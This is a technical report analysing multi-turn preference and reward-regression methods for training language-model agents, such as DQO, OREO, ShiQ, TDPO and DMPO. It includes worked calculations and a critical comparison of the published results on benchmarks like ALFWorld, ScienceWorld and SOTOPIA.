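The soft Bellman equation can be trained on directly across turns if the trainer has a reward for each trajectory. Session-level DPO adds up the soft Bellman equations along a trajectory, which cancels the values between turns, and then compares two trajectories to cancel the value of the prompt. Other methods keep the equations separate and train the model to satisfy each one. They don't need pairs, but the values no longer cancel, so the trainer has to learn them too. Unlike session-level DPO, some of these methods also stay correct when replies are random. The worked examples and the comparisons between methods are original calculations unless credited to a paper.

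### One equation for each turn

When the history determines each reply, the optimal policy and its soft values satisfy

$$r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) - \beta\rho_t = 0$$

at every turn. A trainer can start from any policy and any value function $V_\phi$, measure how far the left side is from zero, and minimize the square:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(r(s_t,a_t) + V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t) - \beta\rho_t\Big)^2\right].$$

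This works because only one policy and one value function satisfy the equation everywhere, as *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum et al., 2017) proved. For conversations, this can be proved by working backwards from the last turn. At each state, the policy's probabilities must sum to one, which forces $V$ to be the soft value and leaves only one possible policy.

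Nachum and colleagues used an objective that rewards randomness in the policy and has no reference policy. Their follow-up, Trust-PCL, uses relative entropy, also called the KL divergence, according to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

Adding up the equations from turn $t$ to the end gives a multi-step version:

$$V(s_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{T}\big(r(s_k,a_k) - \beta\rho_k\big).$$

This property is called path consistency, and Path Consistency Learning (PCL) minimizes its squared error over stretches of several steps. Longer stretches help when the only reward comes at the end, because with the one-step loss the first update changes only the last step, and each later update reaches one step further back.

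The equation holds for bad action sequences as well as good ones. In the earlier example with trajectories A, BC and BD, the utility minus the summed log-ratios is $0 + 0.223$ for A, $0.693 - 0.470$ for BC and $0 + 0.223$ for BD. All three equal the prompt's value of 0.223. Training can therefore use old logs, human-written trajectories or another model's attempts. Ordinary Q-learning doesn't have this property over several steps because its values assume that the best action follows, so the rewards after a poor action don't match those values. The soft Bellman equation corrects this mismatch by subtracting the poor action's negative log-ratio.

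The drawback is that the trainer needs rewards instead of preference labels. For maths and coding agents, a program can often supply the rewards. If people have only compared conversations, the developer must first fit a reward model, the step DPO was designed to avoid.

Training on single trajectories can use problems where the model's attempts all succeed or all fail, which provide no pairs. But these problems may help less than one would hope. If every attempt at a problem earns 0, the reference policy with a value of 0 already satisfies every equation. The failures can help train a value network to recognize hopeless situations, but they provide no reason to change the policy on that problem.

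### Keeping luck out of the equation

When replies are random, the equation holds only on average over the replies. Squaring the error for each sampled reply adds the variance of $V(s_{t+1})$ to the loss. Training can then lower the loss by making the values after good and bad replies more alike, even if this makes the values wrong. Nachum and colleagues acknowledge that their sampled loss is biased in random environments, although the theory behind the loss still holds.

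Suppose a model has only one possible opening and $\beta = 1$. The user's reply is helpful half the time. After a helpful reply, the model chooses between two actions worth 3 and 2. After an unhelpful one, both actions are worth 0. The reference policy picks each action half the time. The optimal policy favours the better action after a helpful reply by log-odds of 1, but the multi-step squared loss, fitted to unlimited conversations from the reference policy, gives log-odds of only 0.62.

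The error comes from the equation for the opening, which requires the utility minus the log-ratios to be the same in every conversation. When a reply happens to be helpful, this difference is too high. The model can offset that luck by staying closer to the reference policy at the next turn, which raises the average log-ratio there and so lowers the difference.

A trainer can prevent this by freezing everything after the current turn. The software still computes the later log-ratios and values, but it treats them as fixed numbers when it updates the model. Each turn then has the regression target

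$$V_\phi(s_t) + \beta\rho_t \;\leftarrow\; r(s_t,a_t) + \text{(frozen estimate of the value that follows)}.$$

Least squares fits the average of the target, and that average is the action's Q-value, so the log-odds in the example become exactly 1. REFUEL's regression tolerates random variation in outcomes for the same reason.

The bias can arise only if the model makes a later choice that training can adjust to compensate for luck. In the earlier example with a risky and a safe opening, the model had no choice after the user's reply, so even the unfrozen squared loss gives the correct log-odds of 0.5, whereas session-level DPO gives −0.20.

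### Training a value network alongside the policy

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, use frozen targets. Their method, Direct Q-function Optimization (DQO), treats each token as an action and trains two networks, the language model and a value network. With $G_t$ for the frozen estimate of the value from step $t$ on, the two losses are

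$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}\big[(G_t - V_\phi(s_t))^2\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_\pi = \mathbb{E}\big[(V_\phi(s_t) + \beta\rho_t - r_t - G_{t+1})^2\big].$$

A parameter $\lambda$ controls how far ahead $G_t$ extends. At $\lambda = 1$, $G_t$ is the full path-consistency sum, and at smaller values it depends more on the value network's predictions. The best setting was $\lambda = 1$. Lowering it to 0.95 reduced accuracy from 64.5% to 60.2% on GSM8K and from 24.9% to 22.6% on MATH, which suggests that the value network's predictions were poor substitutes for the actual results.

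DQO also weights the loss on each trajectory by the ratio of the trajectory's probability under the current model to its probability under the reference policy, capped at $e \approx 2.72$. Ji and colleagues argue that the value loss is otherwise correct only for data sampled from the current policy. This is true during training, but at the optimum the target $G_t$ has the same average whichever action the data contain, so the solution needs no correction. Even so, GSM8K accuracy fell to 58.7% or lower without the weights in the policy loss. This is probably because a real network can't satisfy every equation, and the weights focus training on text it is likely to generate.

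The experiments covered only maths problems. For each training problem, the base model wrote 20 answers, which a program marked right or wrong. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved when the model always picks the most probable next token. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the model on its correct answers only. DRO (Direct Reward Optimization) uses the same kind of squared error but treats the whole answer as one action. The Qwen model had extra fine-tuning on long solutions beforehand.

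| Method | Gemma-1.1 7B, GSM8K | Gemma-1.1 7B, MATH | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7 | 17.0 | 76.6 | 58.6 |
| Rejection sampling | 53.6 | 21.7 | 82.0 | 71.4 |
| DPO | 63.5 | 23.2 | 82.0 | 68.2 |
| DRO | 62.9 | 24.6 | 79.9 | 66.9 |
| DQO | 64.5 | 24.9 | 83.0 | 74.2 |

DQO has the best score in every column. Its one-point lead over DPO on GSM8K is no larger than the standard error of a single score, but its six-point lead on MATH with the Qwen model is well above that error. Rejection sampling also beat DPO on MATH with that model, so learning from failures was not an advantage in itself.

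Ji and colleagues leave tool calls out of their derivation and say in a footnote that, if replies are random, sampled replies can replace the reply probabilities. This is nearly right because the targets are frozen, but the cap on the weights is still a problem. Without the cap, the weights have the same average after every reply, so lucky and unlucky replies count in the right proportions. The cap can lower that average more after some replies than after others, which lets luck affect the fit again.

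*Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) uses path consistency to derive OREO (Offline Reasoning Optimization), which is almost the same method as DQO. At $\lambda = 1$, the two methods have identical squared errors. OREO has no trajectory weights, and it adds a separate KL penalty to the policy loss to stabilize training. It freezes the later log-ratios so that every step contributes equally to the gradient. This also makes the squared errors valid when replies are random, though Wang and colleagues don't use the freezing for that purpose, and they define the next state as a fixed function of the state and action.

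The added KL penalty changes the solution. At the optimal policy, the average gradient of the squared errors is zero, but the penalty still pulls the model towards the reference policy. OREO is therefore exact only without the penalty, which keeps the trained model closer to the reference than $\beta$ alone would.

OREO was also tested on ALFWorld, an agent benchmark of household tasks, with 140 test tasks in familiar rooms and 134 in unfamiliar ones. It was trained on 3,119 household trajectories to which Song and colleagues had added reasoning. The simulator is deterministic, but a drawer's contents can still be random to the agent if nothing in the history reveals them. Wang and colleagues report that OREO beat rejection sampling, DPO and KTO on both maths and ALFWorld. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with OREO reached 52.5% on MATH using only the original training problems.

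After training, OREO's value network can also help choose the model's next step. For maths, the model can write several possible next steps, keep the ones with the highest values and continue from there. This improved MATH accuracy by up to 17.9% in relative terms over always picking the most probable token. In ALFWorld, an agent can't try several actions and go back, so it samples several and takes the one with the highest value.

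### Reading the value from the logits

A value network for a large language model is expensive. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, avoid it by storing the value in the language model's own logits, $\ell(s,a)$. DPO leaves the constant added to all the logits at a state undetermined, and ShiQ trains that constant to represent the value. With $v_\ell(s) = \log\sum_a e^{\ell(s,a)}$, which a computer can easily calculate for single tokens, the loss is

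$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ShiQ}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\sum_{k=t}^{T}\big(r_k - \beta\rho_k\big) - \beta\big[v_\ell(s_t) - v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\big]\right)^2\right].$$

This is path consistency from every token to the end, with $\beta[v_\ell - v_{\text{ref}}]$ in place of the value. The printed loss also allows discounting. Subtracting $v_{\text{ref}}$ gives training a good starting point. If all rewards were zero, the reference policy would already be optimal, and the loss there would be zero. Without the subtraction, the loss would be positive, and training would first have to adjust constants that have no effect on the text. Training without the subtraction did worse on both single-turn and multi-turn data. A one-step version also failed to pass the final reward back through the response.

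Clavier and colleagues prove that the optimal policy minimizes the ShiQ loss if the data cover everything the reference policy could write. They add in a footnote that their results generally hold for random transitions too, but they qualify this for path consistency in the appendix, where they say the equation extends to random transitions but the squared loss would be biased. OREO and DQO avoid that bias, but they require the second network. The ShiQ loss adjusts all the later log-ratios together, freezing none of them, so the 0.62 in the example above applies to it.

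The multi-turn test used BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls functions over several turns and a program checks the resulting state. Cohere's 7-billion-parameter model earned more reward when trained with ShiQ than with session-level DPO or the multi-turn version of Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG). CoPG uses rewards but compares two trajectories so that the prompt's value cancels. The benchmark had only 200 samples, of which 40 were for testing, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points.

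Clavier and colleagues attribute the result to ShiQ's use of each reward's position in the conversation. Their appendix supports a modest version of this explanation, since a variant with one squared error per turn did as well as one with an error for every token. On single responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, one squared error for the whole response was also enough.

In a small grid world, ShiQ was the only method that consistently collected both an intermediate reward of 4 and a final reward of 3. DPO and CoPG reached the goal but missed the intermediate reward. The baselines learned only from the reward at the end of each trajectory, so the result reflects ShiQ's extra information as much as its loss.

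A simpler test shows an advantage of regression on rewards. The test had three actions with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, and preference labels that always favoured the action with the higher reward. ShiQ found the optimal policy and DPO did not. These labels break DPO's Bradley-Terry assumption, as ETO's labels do, whereas ShiQ doesn't use preferences.

### Token-level DPO and its extra KL term

Zeng and colleagues keep the preference pairs and instead change the objective at each token. Their method, Token-level Direct Preference Optimization (TDPO), maximizes

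$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

at each state. $A_{\text{ref}}$ is the action's advantage if the reference policy makes all the later choices. The solution multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{Q_{\text{ref}}/\beta}$, with a normalizer $Z(s)$ that depends on the state. Zeng and colleagues note, like Shi and colleagues, that these normalizers differ between two responses and so can't cancel as in DPO.

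They remove the normalizer within each state instead. The log-ratio satisfies $\beta\rho(a) = Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a) - \beta\log Z(s)$. Averaging this over the reference policy's own choices and subtracting the average eliminates $Z(s)$ and leaves

$$A_{\text{ref}}(s,a) = \beta\rho(a) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

A response's score is the sum of these advantages, so the loss compares log-ratios plus KL terms. This KL divergence is taken in the opposite direction from the one in the objective.

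The extra KL term therefore follows from the objective, but the regret argument alone doesn't require it. When each token fixes the next state, any policy's advantages add up to the total reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so the optimal policy's soft advantages would work equally well and lead to ordinary DPO. The KL term appears because Zeng and colleagues chose the reference policy's advantages.

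In the example with A, BC and BD, TDPO's log-ratio margin of BC over A is 0.634. The KL term at the state after B adds 0.059, bringing the total to the expected $\ln 2$. The resulting policy is the same as the one from Zhang's method, since both methods assume that the old policy will make the later choices. It scores 0.2227 on the multi-turn objective, compared with 0.2231 for the optimum, so this assumption barely lowers the score here.

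The second version, TDPO2, performed best but departs from this derivation. In the derived loss, the KL term for the preferred response pushes the model away from the reference along that response. To make training more stable, Zeng and colleagues froze that term and multiplied the whole KL difference by 0.5. They compared the versions on single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's data, using Pythia 2.8B. Accuracy measures agreement with the preferred responses, and entropy measures the variety of the model's answers.

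| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.4% | 3.20 |
| TDPO as derived | 60.1% | 4.73 |
| TDPO2 | 67.3% | 4.92 |

The derived loss accounts for most of the gain in variety but less than a point of the gain in accuracy. The rest of both gains came from changes that the theory doesn't justify.

Random replies affect TDPO much as they affect session-level DPO. In the example with a risky and a safe opening, the first-turn KL terms are the same for both conversations, so they cancel. The model has no choice at the final turn, so the KL there is zero. The loss therefore reduces to session-level DPO, and training on it again favors the safe opening. The loss would be exact if annotators judged turns by the reference policy's advantages and ignored luck in the replies.

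### Do pairs fix the credit for each turn?

With enough data, DPO can assign credit to individual turns. If replies are deterministic and comparisons link all the trajectories the reference policy could produce, directly or through a chain, the loss fixes every trajectory's probability and therefore every turn's log-ratio. This rebuts Wang and colleagues' objection that DPO has "no credit assignment" because it replaces an equation for every step with one for the whole trajectory, as well as the similar objection in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*. Clavier and colleagues prove a corresponding result for rewards, in which a single squared error per response is enough to recover the optimal policy.

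With missing comparisons, the credit can be arbitrary. Suppose the data in the example compare only BC with A. The loss requires a margin of $\ln 2$ but doesn't determine how to divide it:

| Solution | Probability of B | Probability of C after B |
|---|---|---|
| All credit to B | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| All credit to C | 0.5 | 1 |
| Optimal policy | 0.6 | 0.667 |

All three policies fit the comparisons equally well. Adding comparisons of BC with BD is enough to decide between them, because those two conversations share the turn B and differ only afterwards. So a developer who wants reliable credit for single turns should collect some pairs that first differ at a late turn, as well as pairs that differ early. Two independent attempts at a task usually differ from the first turn.

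Having an equation for every turn doesn't remove this difficulty by itself. On a single trajectory with rewards, any log-ratios can make every squared error zero if each $V(s_t)$ is set to the sum over the remaining turns of the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio. This is possible because each turn adds an unknown value along with its equation. The equations constrain the log-ratios only when several trajectories pass through the same state or when the value network generalizes from one state to similar ones.

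A value network may generalize better than the log-ratios of a policy trained on pairs, since it is trained directly to predict the outcome. Ji and colleagues show one example, a wrong solution to a problem about baseball cards. The predicted value was between 0.60 and 0.80 during the correct steps, fell to 0.10 at the first error and reached 0.001 a step later. It then rose to 0.47, although the solution was still wrong. Because the example was hand-picked from the training set, it shows that a value network can locate an error but not how reliably it does so.

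Supplying step rewards directly raised DQO's accuracy by only 0.5 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MATH. To compute these rewards, the model wrote 20 continuations from each partial answer in a failed solution, and the partial answer counted as correct so far if at least one continuation succeeded. These rewards change the objective as well as how credit is assigned to steps, because a solution that goes wrong at the last of five segments can earn 0.8 for the first four.

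### Session-level DPO as a source of step rewards

Some researchers use DPO's log-ratios to guide a later stage of reinforcement learning instead of using the DPO-trained model as the final agent. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) introduces one such method, iStar. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), iStar trains its reward model with trajectory-level DPO on pairs of successful and unsuccessful runs, then uses each turn's log-ratio as that turn's reward. The method needs no labels for individual steps and doesn't require the agent to replay the environment from the middle of a run.

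The agent learns from two advantages. One is based on each trajectory's final outcome and is high if the run did better than others. The other is based on each action's implicit reward, measured relative to all the step rewards in the batch. iStar can use both with various reinforcement learning algorithms, and its main example is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares several attempts at the same task. The reward model is also updated throughout training, so each round uses the version from the previous training step.

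In the deterministic case with full coverage, the theory supports this use of log-ratios because a turn's scaled log-ratio is its optimal advantage, a sensible measure of how much to encourage the action. But this advantage assumes that the reward model's own policy makes the later choices, and the agent may choose worse. With limited data, the step rewards also have the same ambiguity as in the table above. A reward model trained only on BC and A could give all the credit to B or all of it to C, and the agent would learn from whichever split training produced.

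Random replies distort the step rewards too. If the better outcome always wins the comparison, the DPO-trained reward model in the risky-and-safe example rates the risky opening 1.10 below the safe one, even though the risky opening's expected utility is 0.5 higher. The outcome advantages correctly favor the risky opening, because they average the actual results of many runs. The agent therefore receives conflicting signals about the opening, and their relative weights determine which one prevails.

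## What do the experiments show?

The experiments show at most a small advantage for DMPO over session-level DPO, and none shows that the occupancy constraint causes it. DMPO did slightly better in most of Shi and colleagues' own tests. The two methods nearly tied in the one comparison by another group that trained models with both losses on the same data. Calculations and comparisons between papers in this section are original to this report unless credited.

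### Noisy and filtered failures

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld. As in ETO, they paired expert trajectories with a fine-tuned model's own attempts at the training tasks. The expert trajectory was always preferred. Many of the model's attempts repeated the same action or contained meaningless words. The researchers used these attempts as the rejected trajectories in the "noisy" test and the remaining attempts in the "clean" test.

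The table gives the noisy results as average reward out of 100, over three random seeds. Unseen tasks differ from the training tasks in important ways, such as having new objects or goals.

| Model and loss | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 64.1 | 60.1 | 57.6 | 47.4 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, DMPO | 66.6 | 61.9 | 58.4 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
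| Mistral-7B, DPO | 63.7 | 70.0 | 62.9 | 74.5 | 88.3 |
| Mistral-7B, DMPO | 64.3 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 74.2 | 88.8 |

DMPO leads in eight of the ten comparisons, but its average lead is only 0.6 points. Its biggest lead is 2.5 points, for Llama on WebShop, and its biggest deficit is 4.1 points, for Llama on seen ALFWorld tasks. Some of the leads are tiny, such as Mistral's half-point lead on unseen ALFWorld tasks, which is less than one extra task out of 134.

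The reported variation between seeds, at most 1.5 points, understates the uncertainty because it reflects only differences between training runs, which are all tested on the same 134 to 241 tasks. The 4.1-point loss on ALFWorld is about six tasks out of 140, and a different set of tasks could easily change it.

Both losses may have made the Llama agent worse on ALFWorld. Song and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on expert trajectories alone and got 60.0 on seen tasks and 67.2 on unseen ones, well above the scores with either loss in the noisy test. But Shi and colleagues trained their own starting agent and didn't report its ALFWorld score.

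Shi and colleagues ran the clean test with Llama on two of the benchmarks. The next table adds Song and colleagues' original results for ETO, which uses the session-level DPO loss.

| Agent | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, Song and colleagues | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 |
| ETO, Song and colleagues | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 |
| Imitation only, Shi and colleagues | 63.1 | 56.8 | 56.0 |
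| ETO, rerun by Shi and colleagues | 69.8 | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| DMPO | 70.1 | 72.4 | 61.7 |

DMPO beats the rerun of ETO by 0.3, 3.9 and 0.6 points, but the original ETO agent scored higher than DMPO on both ScienceWorld test sets. The 10.6-point difference between the two groups' starting agents on seen tasks puts DMPO at a disadvantage in that comparison. Still, the two ETO results on seen tasks are 5.3 points apart, more than DMPO's lead over the rerun.

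The clean test may not isolate the effect of the loss, because ETO collects new failures and retrains over several rounds, and Shi and colleagues don't make clear whether DMPO trained on the same pairs. The quality of the rejected trajectories seems to matter more than the loss. DMPO scores 3.3 to 10.5 points higher in the clean test than in the noisy one, and the DPO loss scores 3.5 to 8.4 points higher.

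Shi and colleagues' claim that every fine-tuning method improved on the untuned model by at least 49% depends on a misprint. They took the untuned model's scores from Song and colleagues but printed its ScienceWorld scores as 38.0 and 31.0 instead of 3.8 and 3.1, so the true improvements are much larger. The error doesn't affect the comparison between losses.

### Tuning the discount factor

Shi and colleagues also varied the discount factor $\gamma$ on WebShop. Both base models did best with a smaller $\gamma$ when the failures were noisy and a larger $\gamma$ when they were clean. They explain that a small $\gamma$ reduces the influence of the late turns, where the noise is, while a large $\gamma$ lets the model learn from late turns when they are useful.

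This explanation is plausible, but any weights that decline over the conversation might have the same effect. Changing $\gamma$ also rescales the loss. In a five-turn trajectory, DMPO's weights sum to 2.98 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1.11 at $\gamma = 0.1$, compared with 5 for session-level DPO. Unless $\beta$ is retuned for each $\gamma$, the sweep changes both the emphasis on early turns and the overall strength of the penalty.

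For DMPO, Shi and colleagues tuned $\beta$ over nine values and $\gamma$ over ten, which allows 90 combinations. They don't describe a similar search for the DPO baseline, which has no $\gamma$ and so would have at most nine settings on the same grid. Trying more settings makes it more likely that one scores well by luck. Suppose all settings were equally good and their scores varied independently by about half a point. The best of 90 would then score about 1.2 points above average, and the best of nine about 0.7 points above. That half-point difference is close to DMPO's average lead in the noisy test.

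The problem is worse if Shi and colleagues used the same tasks for tuning and for the final scores. They list training and test tasks for each benchmark but no validation tasks.

### A near-tie on social dialogues

Ma and colleagues compare ETO and DMPO more directly, training both on the same pairs. They used SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two agents with private goals negotiate, cooperate or compete in conversation. GPT-4o rates how well each agent achieves its goal, from 0 to 10, and how the relationship changes, from −5 to 5. The tested agent talks to a copy of itself in 450 tasks and to two OpenAI models in another 900.

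| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: goal / relationship in self-chat | Llama-3.1-8B: average of all six ratings | Mistral v0.3: goal / relationship in self-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.81 / 3.05 | 5.16 | 7.89 / 2.98 |
| ETO | 8.29 / 3.39 | 5.45 | 8.30 / 3.27 |
| DMPO | 8.28 / 3.37 | 5.43 | 8.34 / 3.26 |
| SDPO | 8.56 / 3.69 | 5.63 | 8.48 / 3.49 |

ETO's average is 0.02 higher than DMPO's with Llama and about 0.02 lower with Mistral, where the average covers the four reported ratings. Each figure comes from a single test run in which both agents' outputs were randomly sampled, so these gaps are too small to show that either loss is better.

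Another result in the paper suggests roughly how noisy the ratings are. SDPO uses GPT-4o to choose how many turns each training segment should contain, and it chose three turns for 89% of the pairs. When Ma and colleagues fixed the length at three for every pair, the self-chat goal rating fell from 8.56 to 8.40. They credit the automatic selection for the difference, but the two datasets were almost the same, so some of the 0.16 gap may be chance. That gap is far larger than the one between ETO and DMPO.

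There is also some doubt about which weights Ma and colleagues tested. The formula they print for DMPO leaves out the factor $\gamma^{t-1}$, giving

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t+1}}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

This hardly matters when $\gamma$ is close to 1, but it reverses the effect when $\gamma$ is small. In a five-turn conversation with $\gamma = 0.1$, the printed formula gives the last turn a weight of 0.9, while DMPO's own formula gives it less than 0.0001. If the code followed the printed formula with a small $\gamma$, the "DMPO" agent was trained with almost equal weights, and we should expect it to tie with ETO.

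SDPO's lead over ETO and DMPO can't be attributed to its loss alone, because those two methods learned from sessions sampled from the start instead of from SDPO's branching sessions. Using SDPO's data, Ma and colleagues got a self-chat goal rating of 8.56 by training on the selected segments and 8.19 by training on every turn after the error. Choosing which turns to train on made a bigger difference than switching between ETO and DMPO. However, GPT-4o both located the errors and rated the results, so the agent may have learned to produce what GPT-4o in particular rates highly.

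### Why unequal lengths can cause trouble

Shi and colleagues' strongest evidence for DMPO is a test of trajectory length. They divided the noisy ScienceWorld failures into three groups by maximum length, with the same number of pairs in each, and trained Mistral on each group. As the failures got longer, the DPO agent's performance fell quickly, while the DMPO agent's stayed fairly steady. Shi and colleagues attribute this to DMPO's length normalization.

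Ma and colleagues observed something similar when they gave the preferred and rejected segments different lengths. These are their Llama ratings in self-chat.

| Preferred turns | Rejected turns | Goal | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 1 | 7.77 | 3.08 |
| 5 | 3 | 8.07 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 3 | training collapsed | training collapsed |
| 3 | 5 | training collapsed | training collapsed |

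They take these results as support for their theory that unequal lengths leave behind copies of a normalizing constant. But the theory doesn't explain why training collapsed only when the rejected segment was longer, because a leftover constant would shift the margin by the same amount in either direction.

A simpler explanation is that unequal lengths create a shortcut. Suppose training lowers the log-ratio of every turn by $d$, whether the turn is good or bad. If $W_w$ and $W_l$ are the total weights of the preferred and rejected trajectories, the margin grows by

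$$\beta\,d\,(W_l - W_w).$$

With one preferred turn and three rejected turns at equal weight, lowering the log-probability of every turn by $d$ raises the preference margin by $2\beta d$. The model can therefore keep lowering the loss by making all its usual messages less likely, which moves probability to text that isn't in the data and would soon make the agent incoherent.

When the preferred segment is longer, the model can lower the loss simply by making every message more likely. This does less damage because probabilities can't exceed 1, and the result resembles imitation of the preferred sessions. The ratings fit this explanation, since the agent trained on three preferred turns and one rejected turn scored 7.77 and 3.08, close to the 7.76 and 3.05 of an agent that only imitated the preferred sessions.

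The soft Bellman derivation assumes comparisons that cover every trajectory the reference policy could produce, which leaves the model no text outside the data to move probability to. Real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of the possible conversations, so the shortcut doesn't contradict the derivation. In whole sessions, the preferred trajectory is sometimes longer than the rejected one and sometimes shorter, so the two shortcuts partly cancel. This may be why ETO trains without collapsing.

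Shi and colleagues' length test probably involves the same shortcut, since a long failure has a larger total weight than a short success. With equal weights, a 40-turn failure has four times the total weight of a 10-turn success. The ratio falls to 2.0 with DMPO's weights at $\gamma = 0.9$, to 1.5 with plain discount weights $\gamma^{t-1}$, and to 1 with averaging. DMPO therefore reduces the imbalance, but less than plain discounting, which ignores the trajectory's length.

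Repeated actions make the problem worse. Suppose the last 30 turns of the failed trajectory repeat one useless action, and training lowers the log-probability of each repetition by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal weights, this adds 3 to the margin. The pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.50 to 0.05, so the model learns little about the early mistake that led to the loop. With DMPO's weights at $\gamma = 0.5$, the same change adds only about 0.0002, so the margin still has to come from the early turns.

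*DiaTool-DPO* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses data in which preferred and rejected conversations differ systematically in length. It trains assistants to ask for missing information before calling a tool, and to decline when no tool fits the request. In the pairs about missing information, the preferred conversation averages 4.1 turns and the rejected one 2.8. In the pairs about declining, the preferred conversation has one turn and the rejected one averages 2.3. The method divides DMPO-style weights by their sum, so that every trajectory has a total weight of 1, which removes the length shortcut. It also subtracts a fixed margin.

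Their ablation comes closest to a fair test of the weights. It compares equally weighted DPO, DPO with DMPO-style weights, and versions with the normalized weights and the margin. They call the effect of adding the DMPO-style weights "contrary to the findings of DMPO". However, their printed formula also omits $\gamma^{t-1}$, so the result may not apply to DMPO's actual weights.

The equal-weight version scored about as well on asking for information and declining as further imitation of the preferred conversations, without the 45% drop in tool-calling performance that the imitation caused. The rejected conversations were therefore useful even without special weights. The full method approached GPT-4o's performance, with 94.8% for asking for information and 91% for declining, compared with 44% and 9.6% for the baseline.

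### Weighting turns by confidence

Turn weights can also depend on the reference policy's confidence instead of the turn's position, as in *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper computes each turn's average log-probability per token and converts it back to a probability. A turn gets a weight of 0.2 if that probability exceeds 0.9, and a weight of 1 otherwise. The idea is that the fine-tuned model already handles confident turns well, so training should concentrate on the others.

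Their full method, tlm-DRE, also replaces the DPO loss. Without turn weights, the new loss is the rejected trajectory's probability ratio minus the preferred trajectory's log-ratio. Making both trajectories less likely can't lower this loss without limit, because the rejected ratio can't fall below zero while the preferred trajectory's term keeps growing. Zhao and colleagues tested the two changes separately on Qwen2.5-7B. The scores are average rewards out of 100.

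| Method | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 70.7 | 83.6 | 71.8 | 61.8 |
| ETO | 75.0 | 86.6 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
| DPO with confidence weights | 74.8 | 87.3 | 72.3 | 63.4 |
| New loss with equal weights | 75.0 | 89.3 | 72.3 | 63.9 |
| tlm-DRE | 75.5 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 64.5 |

Confidence weights improve on ETO by 3.2 points on seen ScienceWorld tasks, close to DMPO's 3.9-point gain in the clean test. On the other test sets the differences are under one point, as they were for DMPO in the clean test. So a developer can get gains of about this size without an occupancy constraint or position-based weights. However, the base models differ, and the comparison has no equal-weight run with a lower $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ might have the same effect as reducing many of the weights to 0.2.

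Zhao and colleagues also list DMPO, but their figures for it are not independent evidence. With Llama-2-7B, they give DMPO 43.3 and 55.0 on ALFWorld, which match Shi and colleagues' noisy results exactly, and 72.4 and 61.7 on ScienceWorld, which match the clean ones. Their ALFWorld scores for ETO, 68.6 and 72.4, match Song and colleagues' original results. The table could therefore mislead readers about the gap between DMPO and ETO, which is 25 points there on seen ALFWorld tasks but was 4.1 points in the only test that ran both losses under the same conditions. Zhao and colleagues also mention five runs for all the results in the table caption but three in the appendix.

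Session-level DPO sometimes does worse than imitation alone. On seen ScienceWorld tasks, the Qwen agent scored 71.8 after imitation and 69.1 after DPO. On HotpotQA, where agents search for information to answer questions, Zhao and colleagues report that 27.8% of answers matched exactly after imitation, 26.4% after DPO and 33.8% after tlm-DRE. In a separate ALFWorld test with more steps allowed, tlm-DRE scored 92.4, against 90.8 for GiGPO, a method that learns from fresh attempts during training.

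One of Zhao and colleagues' examples also casts doubt on weighting early turns more heavily. In a failed ALFWorld run, the first nine turns were correct and the tenth was the mistake. If such a run lasted 20 turns, DMPO at $\gamma = 0.9$ would give the tenth turn a weight of 0.30, less than any of the nine correct turns before it. In Ma and colleagues' social dialogues, by contrast, GPT-4o located 78% of the errors at the first or third message. Heavier early weights may therefore suit some tasks much better than others.

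*Agentic-DPO* compares only single actions at the same state, so there are no trajectory lengths to balance. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers, a 9-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded 41.4% of the time, compared with 21.7% after imitation alone and 40.0% with online reinforcement learning using GRPO. The study includes ETO among its baselines but not DMPO, so it doesn't compare the two.

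### The missing experiment

None of these experiments separates the occupancy argument from the simpler idea of giving late turns less weight. A suitable experiment would train one starting agent on one set of pairs and vary only the weights. The useful comparisons are:

| Weights to compare | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Equal weights and $\gamma^{t-1}$ | Reducing the influence of late turns |
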